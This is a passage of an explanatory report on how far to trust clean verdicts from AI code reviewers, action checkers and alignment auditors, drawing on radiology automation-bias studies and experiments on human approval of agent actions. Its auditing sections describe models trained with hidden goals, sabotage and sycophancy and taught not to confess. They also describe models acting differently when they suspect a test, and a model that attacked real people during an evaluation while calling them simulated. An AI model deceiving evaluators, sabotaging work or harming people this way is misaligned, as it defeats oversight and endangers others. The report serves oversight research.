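The action checkers did far better than the code reviewers, but their work was easier. Shen and colleagues and Dong gave the code reviewers only faulty code that had already passed some tests, so the obvious bugs were gone. OpenAI's false-alarm rate is also approximate, because it counts as a false alarm any request that a user had approved and the checker refused, and some users may have approved something they shouldn't have.

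Dong's results show that catching more faults doesn't necessarily make a clean verdict stronger. One reading per program caught 10.7 percent of the faulty programs, eight readings caught 30 percent, and twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2 percent. But the extra readings also produced more objections to sound code, so the combined verdict after twenty readings is about as weak as the one after eight.

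The owner's definition of a clean verdict can matter even more. Dong's auditors grade each finding as a blocker or as advice. One model blocked only 3.6 percent of the faulty programs and 3.3 percent of the sound ones, so the absence of a block was almost no evidence that a program was sound. Yet the model commented on 59.1 percent of the faulty programs and 34 percent of the sound ones. An owner who checked only for blockers would have missed most of its findings.

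Some of the misses in Dong's results may be due to flaws in the test. Of the 57 faulty programs that none of the first three model families flagged, two AI raters judged that 44 had a written specification that didn't settle what the hidden test required. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem with more than half of their wrong patches. A human reviewer who had only the specification might have missed those faults too. But a clean verdict still won't protect an owner who cares about the unstated requirement.

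### Figures about flags and figures about clean verdicts

Most of the figures that vendors publish about their AI reviewers describe the comments the reviewers make. For example, Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced its code reviewer. That shows the reviewer is finding more to comment on, but the figure would be the same whether the other 46 percent contained no bugs or a great many.

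Anthropic's figure, that engineers mark less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect, also covers only comments the reviewer made, and if engineers ignore a wrong comment, it isn't counted as incorrect. OpenAI reports that over 80 percent of reactions to its code reviewer's comments are positive and that authors change their code after 52.7 percent of the comments. These figures also depend on people responding to comments, so they don't measure the problems the reviewer missed.

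Pereira and colleagues measured how useful each reviewer's comments were and what share of known bugs it found. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78 percent of the time but found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. Two other reviewers, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the known bugs, although their usefulness scores were 17 points apart. A team that chose a reviewer by the usefulness of its comments would have learned very little about how far to trust its clean verdicts.

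Miss rates and catch rates do describe clean verdicts, but most of the benchmarks that supply them don't measure false alarms. Every pull request in CRBugBench contains a known bug, as does every one used by Pereira and colleagues, so neither test can show how often a reviewer objects to sound code. A reviewer that objected to every line would do very well on catch rate alone. CRBugBench limits this by counting only a review's top five findings. Dong argues that a catch rate should never be quoted without its false-alarm rate, and the results for twenty readings support this.

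The owner would get the most direct answer from the false omission rate, the share of items with clean verdicts that contain a problem. Shen and colleagues come closest with "true success," their term for the share of accepted patches that are correct. To calculate it, they had to combine their error rates with an outside estimate of how many incoming patches are wrong. None of the vendor figures discussed here is a false omission rate, and a vendor can't calculate one for a customer without knowing how many problems the customer's code contains.

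### Automated auditors and planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of the bad behaviours in a real AI model, so researchers test an automated auditor by training a particular behaviour into a model and checking whether the auditor finds it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported three such tests in 2025. In the first, an AI agent examined a model that its trainers had given a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, partly because it tended to settle on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Both rates may be lower on new models, because Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent.

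Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The agent also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to read. Researchers told a third agent which behaviour to test for, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Finding a problem that someone has already described seems much easier than discovering an unknown one, so a clean result from a general search deserves less confidence than one from a test for a specific behaviour.

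Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent running on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and named ten behaviours the model might have, succeeding if any of the ten was right.

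The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation, and 58 percent of the time with the best additional tool. But on the models that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was only 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of training best represents future AI models, so they warn against relying on an auditing tool that has been shown to work on only one type.

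More evidence sometimes made the agent worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from Petri, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 percent. It became much better at finding a tendency to agree with mistaken users, but it more often missed a planted concern for animal welfare, which it had usually found without Petri. The agent spent less time exploring on its own and followed up ideas from Petri's standard scenarios, many of which involve high-stakes sabotage.

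*AuditBench* measures how well an agent searches for planted behaviours, but not how often it would clear a bad model or accuse a good one if it were free to do either. The agent is told that every model has a planted behaviour and must always name ten suspects, so it can never report finding nothing.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closer to testing a real verdict by including harmless models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which judged all five correctly within a two-hour limit.

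The automated part alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summary report and the average scores looked much like those of the harmless models, even though Petri had recorded clear sabotage and had almost always flagged it correctly in the individual transcripts. Combining the transcripts hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is too close to 2 to stand out. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one by one.

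The harmless models in this test also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores next to the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three saboteurs are too few to give a useful miss rate. But the mistake could easily recur, because a clean verdict from Petri is a low average score, which can hide a few terrible transcripts.

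### When the model suspects a test

An auditor can also miss a bad behaviour because the model doesn't show it during the test. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide their behaviour, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest studying models that notice when they are being tested as a next step.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test and letting that belief shape a real choice. This happened in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour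 better or worse.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of a simulation. In reruns, it frequently attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that bad behaviour remains important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same belief is much weaker evidence, because a model trying to pass the test would behave well too.

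How much weaker depends on which scenarios raise the suspicion. Suppose a bad model would misbehave in half of the relevant scenarios if it suspected nothing, but never when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in a random 43 percent of scenarios, it would still misbehave in about 28 percent overall, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 independent scenarios would be about one in 800. But if the scenarios that could tempt it to misbehave are also the ones it recognises as tests, it will pass every scenario, even if thousands more of the same kind are run. A single figure such as 43 percent doesn't distinguish these two cases.

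Testers can discount a clean result only if they can tell that the model suspected it was being tested. They often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. If a model's reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it is doing, a tester who finds no mention of a test will have less reason to assume that the model didn't suspect one.

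## How people rely on automated clean results: controlled experiments

A person may catch a problem that an AI reviewer misses, but the reviewer's verdict can change how hard that person looks. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a developer to rewrite sound code that the AI wrongly flagged, or a project's owner not to look for faults because the AI reported none. The owner's drop in attention is often called *complacency*.

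A wrong alarm is easier to correct than a wrong clean verdict because it gives the developer a specific line to read and disagree with. The best evidence on both mistakes comes from radiology, where doctors have read images with the help of software for decades and later tests can show who had cancer.

### Reading an image that the AI has called normal

In an early study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues, readers working without software recognised 46 percent of a set of cancers. Readers whose detection software had missed those cancers recognised 21 percent. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by having the same radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. In the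 first session they worked alone. In the other three they saw a verdict of "Normal" or "Abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen the verdicts and made 12 of them wrong.

Four of the wrong verdicts called an X-ray with lung cancer "Normal". Unaided, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7 percent of readings of these X-rays. When shown the wrong verdict, they failed to recommend one in 20.7 to 33.0 percent, depending on how the verdict was presented. These estimates rest on only 20 readings per session, with five radiologists each reading four X-rays. Still, the 95 percent intervals for unaided reading (which ends at 16 percent) and for the highest figure (which starts at 21.5 percent) do not overlap.

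A recent experiment with a real AI system found the same effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader caught 71 percent of those cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it.

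Eye-tracking suggested that the readers had searched less. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed lesions to reduced search effort. But a 6 percent drop in fixations seems too small to explain why the number of cancers caught fell by nearly half. The readers may also have noticed suspicious spots and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

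The results on false alarms fit that explanation. When the AI had wrongly flagged a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of cases with the AI and 21 percent without it. If readers take the absence of an AI flag on a spot as evidence that the spot is harmless, they will raise fewer false alarms of their own and miss more cancers.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues concluded vendors should prioritize reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Vendors of code reviewers have tended to prioritize reducing false alarms instead. Extra prompts have a drawback too, because readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over a case with none. The experiment shows how a false clean result can affect experts, but it can't establish the size of the effect in routine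 screening, because it used one vendor's AI, readers with little experience of it, and a deliberately large number of AI errors.

### Experience and the rarity of problems

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from a purported AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

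| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than not. But every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the results don't show how the radiologists would have graded the 12 with wrong suggestions without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

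Experience seems to help most against false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists followed suggested grades that were too high significantly more than the others did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested readers on brain scans where an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these scans unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23.3 percent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent unremarkable with or without the marks.

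The readers in Taib's study were also experienced, and the AI still misled them when it flagged nothing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a plausible explanation is that experts can examine a marked spot and recognise that it is harmless, whereas to correct a wrong clean result they have to search the whole image again. Their expertise doesn't help if they stop searching early.

People also miss more problems when problems are rare, whether or not they trust the AI. Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), pointed out that false negatives rise as prevalence falls. About 0.4 percent of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, so a reader sees hundreds of healthy images for each cancer. Faults should also be rarer in code that has already passed tests and an AI review, so if developers behave like radiologists, the final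 human reviewer will be worse at spotting the faults that remain.

People don't always defer more to software than to colleagues. In British-style double reading, a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who checked an AI's opinion with those who checked a person's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms. Many of its wrong opinions were therefore probably false alarms, the kind of error second readers find easier to correct.

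### Developers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar experiment on code. They planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran on GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a supposedly automated review that listed every planted issue.

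Developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89 percent of its issues on average. Their final reviews were longer and listed more issues than reviews written from scratch, but the extra issues were mostly minor. The median review found 50 percent of the planted issues, with or without ChatGPT. Developers didn't save time or feel more confident with ChatGPT.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews also looked in fewer places. They commented on 371 different lines in total, while developers working alone commented on 484. For one program, three developers working alone found eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, while three who started from the AI review found three such issues.

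Developers scored 50 percent both with and without ChatGPT's reviews, but they found far fewer issues themselves when they had the reviews. The reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept all of those and searched for the rest as well as they did alone, they would have found half of the remaining 58 percent and reached 71 percent in total. They reached 50 percent, so they added only 8 points, or about 14 percent of what ChatGPT had missed. This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. But difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from one half to one seventh.

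Narrower attention isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately while spending more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. How well this strategy works depends on how much the AI finds.

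The developers in Tufano's experiment always received comments from the AI, never a clean verdict, and today's AI reviewers are far better than GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still relied on that experiment for controlled evidence when it reviewed this question in October 2026. An experiment that gave developers an AI approval of faulty code would test the effect of a clean verdict more directly. Until someone runs one, the closest evidence on clean verdicts, which flag nothing, is that developers search less outside the places an AI has flagged.

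### How often people stop a dangerous command

People who argue for human sign-off assume that the person would catch the problem if the AI left the decision to her. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of this assumption with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its action checker, on the same commands.

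The published totals give every combination of decisions:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89 percent. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped six, or about 5 percent. Requiring both approvals for every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers had not seen auto mode's verdict, so its approval can't have made them less careful. A person who did see the approval might have done even worse.

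Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habit is the obvious explanation, and it fits the radiologists' trouble with rare problems. But some of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because people who approve everything quickly get there sooner.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product while arguing for making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working in their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted the files. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, so they may have put finishing the task first. Engineers guarding their own company's data would probably do better, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, though auto mode raised few in earlier tests.

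People did much better in an experiment with no vendor involved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

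The actions in Yan's study were described in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was also mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome it. For example, 88 percent of those who approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

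In another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants then approved 46.1 percent of the overreach. Adding a human decision after an AI check can therefore weaken the protection if the person can overrule a correct refusal.

### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Showing an AI reviewer's error rate next to its verdict might reduce overreliance. The closest experiment measured how people assign blame rather than whether they check the AI's work. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes how Baird and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist being sued over a missed diagnosis. The case involved a brain bleed for 652 jurors and cancer for 682. Some jurors learned that an AI had also called the image normal. Others learned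 this and the AI's false omission rate, which was the 1 percent of cleared images that contained the abnormality.

| What jurors learned | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
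| AI found it; half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Bernstein, who led the study, suggested that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more forgiving once they learn that it makes errors. That explains the last row well, since a tool with so many false alarms is easy to disbelieve. But the 1 percent figure sounds impressive, so jurors may instead have thought it excusable to miss something that such a good tool had missed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group learned of a high false omission rate.

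Under either explanation, disclosing the rate protected the radiologist but didn't show that he had looked more carefully. An owner who merged faulty login code might be protected in the same way if the verdict included a false omission rate, and a very low rate could even persuade him to skip his own check. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, the AI's mistakes misled radiologists even though the researchers had told them that its accuracy score was above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

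### Asking for the person's judgement first

AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with Bernstein, raises another option, which is to have radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's result. Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest showing developers an AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experimental evidence that making people engage with a task before they see an AI's answer reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

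Results in radiology are less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment led by Pesapane in which six radiologists graded 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's grades by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong AI grade in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it before giving their own. When they graded first, they still changed their grade to match a wrong AI grade in 33.9 percent of cases.

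In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants also made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). So making an independent judgement first doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer.

Withholding the AI's verdict until the person has finished their own review may work better for code review than for grading. A radiologist who graded an image 4 can easily persuade herself that the AI's 3 is right. A developer who has written that the login page never locks an account would need a reason to delete the comment, and "no issues found" isn't one. The clean verdict also can't cut her search short, because she has already finished it. This is a prediction. The method also takes real effort, since the developer has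 to do a full review every time.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7 percent among jurors told that he had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, and 52.9 percent among those told that he had first read it without the AI.

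### Changing what people see

Heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the AI roughly halved the errors in Pesapane's experiment. The error rate fell to 17.8 percent when the AI's grade came first and 17.2 percent when it came second. The heatmap session always came last, so practice may have contributed. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

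Highlighting the problems an AI finds may also help people check the work it clears. In the X-ray experiment, the miss rate on falsely cleared images fell from 33.0 to 20.7 percent when boxes marked the suspicious areas on flagged images, even though the cleared images had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left more for searching the others. The session with boxes also came last, so the order may have contributed to the drop. If their explanation is right, an AI code reviewer that pointed to the exact lines of the problems it found would leave people more energy for the pull requests it cleared.

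*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval prompt for an agent's action should contain. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four prompts and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

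| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding the missing facts. The gain from rearranging them could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and half the requests were unsafe, a much higher proportion than one would expect at work. But the result suggests that people approve many bad actions because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. An action checker could show the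 same facts beside its approval.

People blocked less overreach when they set rules in advance than when they were asked each time. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve every action, yet they felt no less in control.

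### When reliance is reasonable

Reliance on an AI reviewer can improve the overall result even if it makes people worse at finding what the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer flags a share *c* of the problems, the developer accepts all of those flags, and she finds a share *b* of the rest. Together they find:

$$c + (1-c)b$$

In Tufano's experiment, the AI caught about 42 percent of problems (*c*), and developers found about 14 percent of the rest (*b*), for the observed total of 50 percent. Developers working alone also found 50 percent, so the gain from the AI's comments offset the weaker search. A reviewer that caught 64 percent of problems, as the best one in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did with bugs found after merging, would raise the total to about 69 percent with the same weak search. If developers searched as carefully as they do alone, the total would be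 82 percent.

But a clean verdict comes with no comments to benefit from, which leaves only the weaker search. An owner can sensibly use an AI reviewer on everything and still be wrong to stop looking after a clean verdict.

The value of a person's own check depends on what they can catch. In the Anthropic study, people stopped about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, so asking them to approve every routine command adds very little. It is better to rely on the checker for routine commands, and a company could save its engineers' attention for a few serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

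Some clean results also deserve trust because the alternative is no better. In a study of more than 30,000 mammographic examinations, an AI's clean results were about as reliable as radiologists', according to Imaging Technology News (2025). That alone proves little, because cancer is so rare. It matters more that the cancers the AI missed were usually small and that the researchers limited their advice to annual screening, as Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. A woman whose cancer the AI misses should have another mammogram a year later, whereas the login code may not be reviewed again until it fails.

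The stakes therefore matter as much as the miss rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the time that AI saves, derives the rule that people should stop checking only when the chance of an error is below a threshold that depends on the stakes. Suppose the owner needs 30 minutes to check the login code and would catch half of any remaining faults, and the company would lose 100 hours to a fault. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 1 percent, so he should check after a clean verdict that leaves a 1.9 percent chance. If the company would lose only five hours to a fault in a button's colour, the threshold is 20 percent and he can merge. If he would catch only one in twenty of the remaining login faults, the threshold for checking the login code rises to 10 percent, and he would do better to use the half hour for something else, perhaps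 finding someone who knows login code.

Overtrust distorts this decision most when the true risk is slightly above the threshold. If the owner thinks the login code is three times safer than it is, he will estimate the 1.9 percent risk at about 0.6 percent and merge without looking. *Counting the Bandages* shows that people who expect fewer errors check less. It suggests telling participants the AI's error rate to find out whether those who barely check trust it too much or have little at stake.

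## What deployed AI reviewers are allowed to approve, and what happened

An owner who merges the login change after a clean verdict has still made the decision, even if he spent two seconds on it. Some companies now merge code or run commands after a clean verdict without anyone looking. The harm a missed problem can do then depends on the rules around the reviewer as well as on its accuracy.

### From comments to approvals

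When Anthropic launched its code reviewer in March 2026, it wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call". OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* likewise recommends Codex to teams that want another signal "before human merge approval". Findings from Anthropic's reviewer don't block a merge by themselves, but each review publishes a machine-readable count of important findings, and a company can have its own automated checks stop the merge if that count is above zero. Those checks should also stop the merge if the count is missing, because Anthropic posts no findings when a review crashes or times out.

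GitHub went further in September 2026, when it let Copilot's approvals count towards the number a project requires. The feature is still a public preview and is off by default, so Copilot normally leaves a comment that doesn't affect the merge. Enterprise administrators can forbid Copilot's approvals or leave the choice to each organisation, and an organisation can do the same for its projects. Project administrators can then choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

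For the login project, an administrator could let Copilot approve changes to the documentation but require a person to approve changes to the login folder. She should also not let Copilot approve changes to package.json, since Copilot doesn't review that file. Nor should Copilot approve changes to the files that hold its own review instructions, because a pull request can rewrite them.

GitHub has since made the verdict easier to interpret. Its November 6 update, *Copilot code review* (2026), added a "Files not reviewed" section that names each skipped file and links to the reason. An owner who reads that section should now notice that package.json was skipped. The update also made Copilot retry a failed review once and let users report an approval assessment they disagree with.

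Another of GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) updates, from November 17, introduced a setting called Adaptive. Copilot chooses one of three levels of effort based on its estimate of a pull request's complexity and risk, and shows which one it used. GitHub's example is a light review for a documentation update and the most thorough one for a change to login logic. If Copilot underestimates a change's complexity or risk, it will review the change less thoroughly, and the owner may not think to question the choice. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's estimate that the three levels catch 57, 61 and 67 percent of issues. The lightest level uses four reviewers and posts a finding only if enough of them agree, so code can come back clean even if one of the four spotted a bug.

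GitHub announced no change to the approval rules in either update. But Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A project that allows Copilot's approvals and requires only one approval might therefore merge code that Copilot both wrote and approved.

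Many companies enforce a *separation of duties*, which means that whoever makes a change cannot also approve it. In its training material, Anthropic warns that requiring a certain number of approvals doesn't guarantee this, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. It advises companies to require approval from code owners, the people a project names as responsible for particular files, and to make sure that every file has an owner and every owner is a person. It also tells them to keep the owners' credentials away from AI agents. An agent with those credentials could approve a change in a person's name, and the record would look normal.

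Other projects are moving towards AI approval. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers. The system, GreenLight, is an open-source take on RADAR, which Meta uses to merge code internally.

| AI reviewer | What a clean verdict does | Main limit on its authority |
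|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code reviewer | Informs the person who approves | It can't approve or block |
| Codex code review | Informs the person who approves | OpenAI presents it as a signal before human approval |
| Copilot, default settings | Informs the person who approves | It doesn't count towards required approvals |
| Copilot, approvals turned on | Counts as one approval | Chosen file paths only; a new edit cancels it |
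| Meta's RADAR | Can merge the change with no human review | Eligibility rules and a risk score |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's action checkers | Lets the action run immediately | They see only actions that come up for review |

Anthropic also designed its action checker never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

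### How RADAR merges code without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Changes per developer had risen 51 percent in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase. The average human-merged change had also roughly doubled in size, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

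RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code subject to the US law on financial reporting, and anything that already needs extra reviews. For a change written by a person, the author must have a suitable role or enough past contributions, and must belong to a team that answers calls when its software fails. The change can't be a draft or one that somebody has already rejected.

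For an AI agent, Meta looks at the *runbook*, the standing prompt that tells the agent what kind of change to make, such as removing unused code. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must have caused no *production incidents* (failures in the running service). Human reviewers must have rejected few of its changes, and few may have been *reverted*, or undone after merging. It must also have merged enough changes for this record to be meaningful. Each runbook has a daily limit of up to 2,000 changes, and Meta permanently bars some that have caused incidents.

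Next, a machine-learning model gives each change a risk score, based mainly on how likely it is to cause an incident. Meta sets the cut-off as a percentile, so at P5 only the safest 5 percent of changes pass, and at P50 the safest half do. The default for changes written by people is P5. In parts of the company, most AI agents get P20 and runbooks with a good record get P50. AI-written changes can get a looser cut-off than human-written ones, probably because a runbook makes one narrow kind of change and has a record to judge it by. One organisation within Meta has relaxed the cut-off for bots so far that the decision depends almost entirely on the AI review.

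The AI reviewer then checks the code for signs of safety, such as a change that only affects formatting, adds logging or adds tests, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password. It approves a change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. The model assigns the confidence score itself, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a score of 8 turn out to be sound.

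If an AI agent's change passes, RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it, and then merges it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change meets those too, nobody has to review it.

One group of changes skips the AI review. When Meta uses a script to make the same mechanical edit in many places, it can approve the script once instead of checking each edit. If RADAR's totals include these changes, part of its record comes from code the AI reviewer never read.

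At Meta, the login change would probably have gone to a human reviewer. Code that controls who can log in is unlikely to score among the safest 5 percent of changes, and the AI reviewer treats a possible login bypass as a sign of risk.

### Why RADAR's record doesn't measure its reviewer

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes at Meta and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These results are less impressive than they look because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

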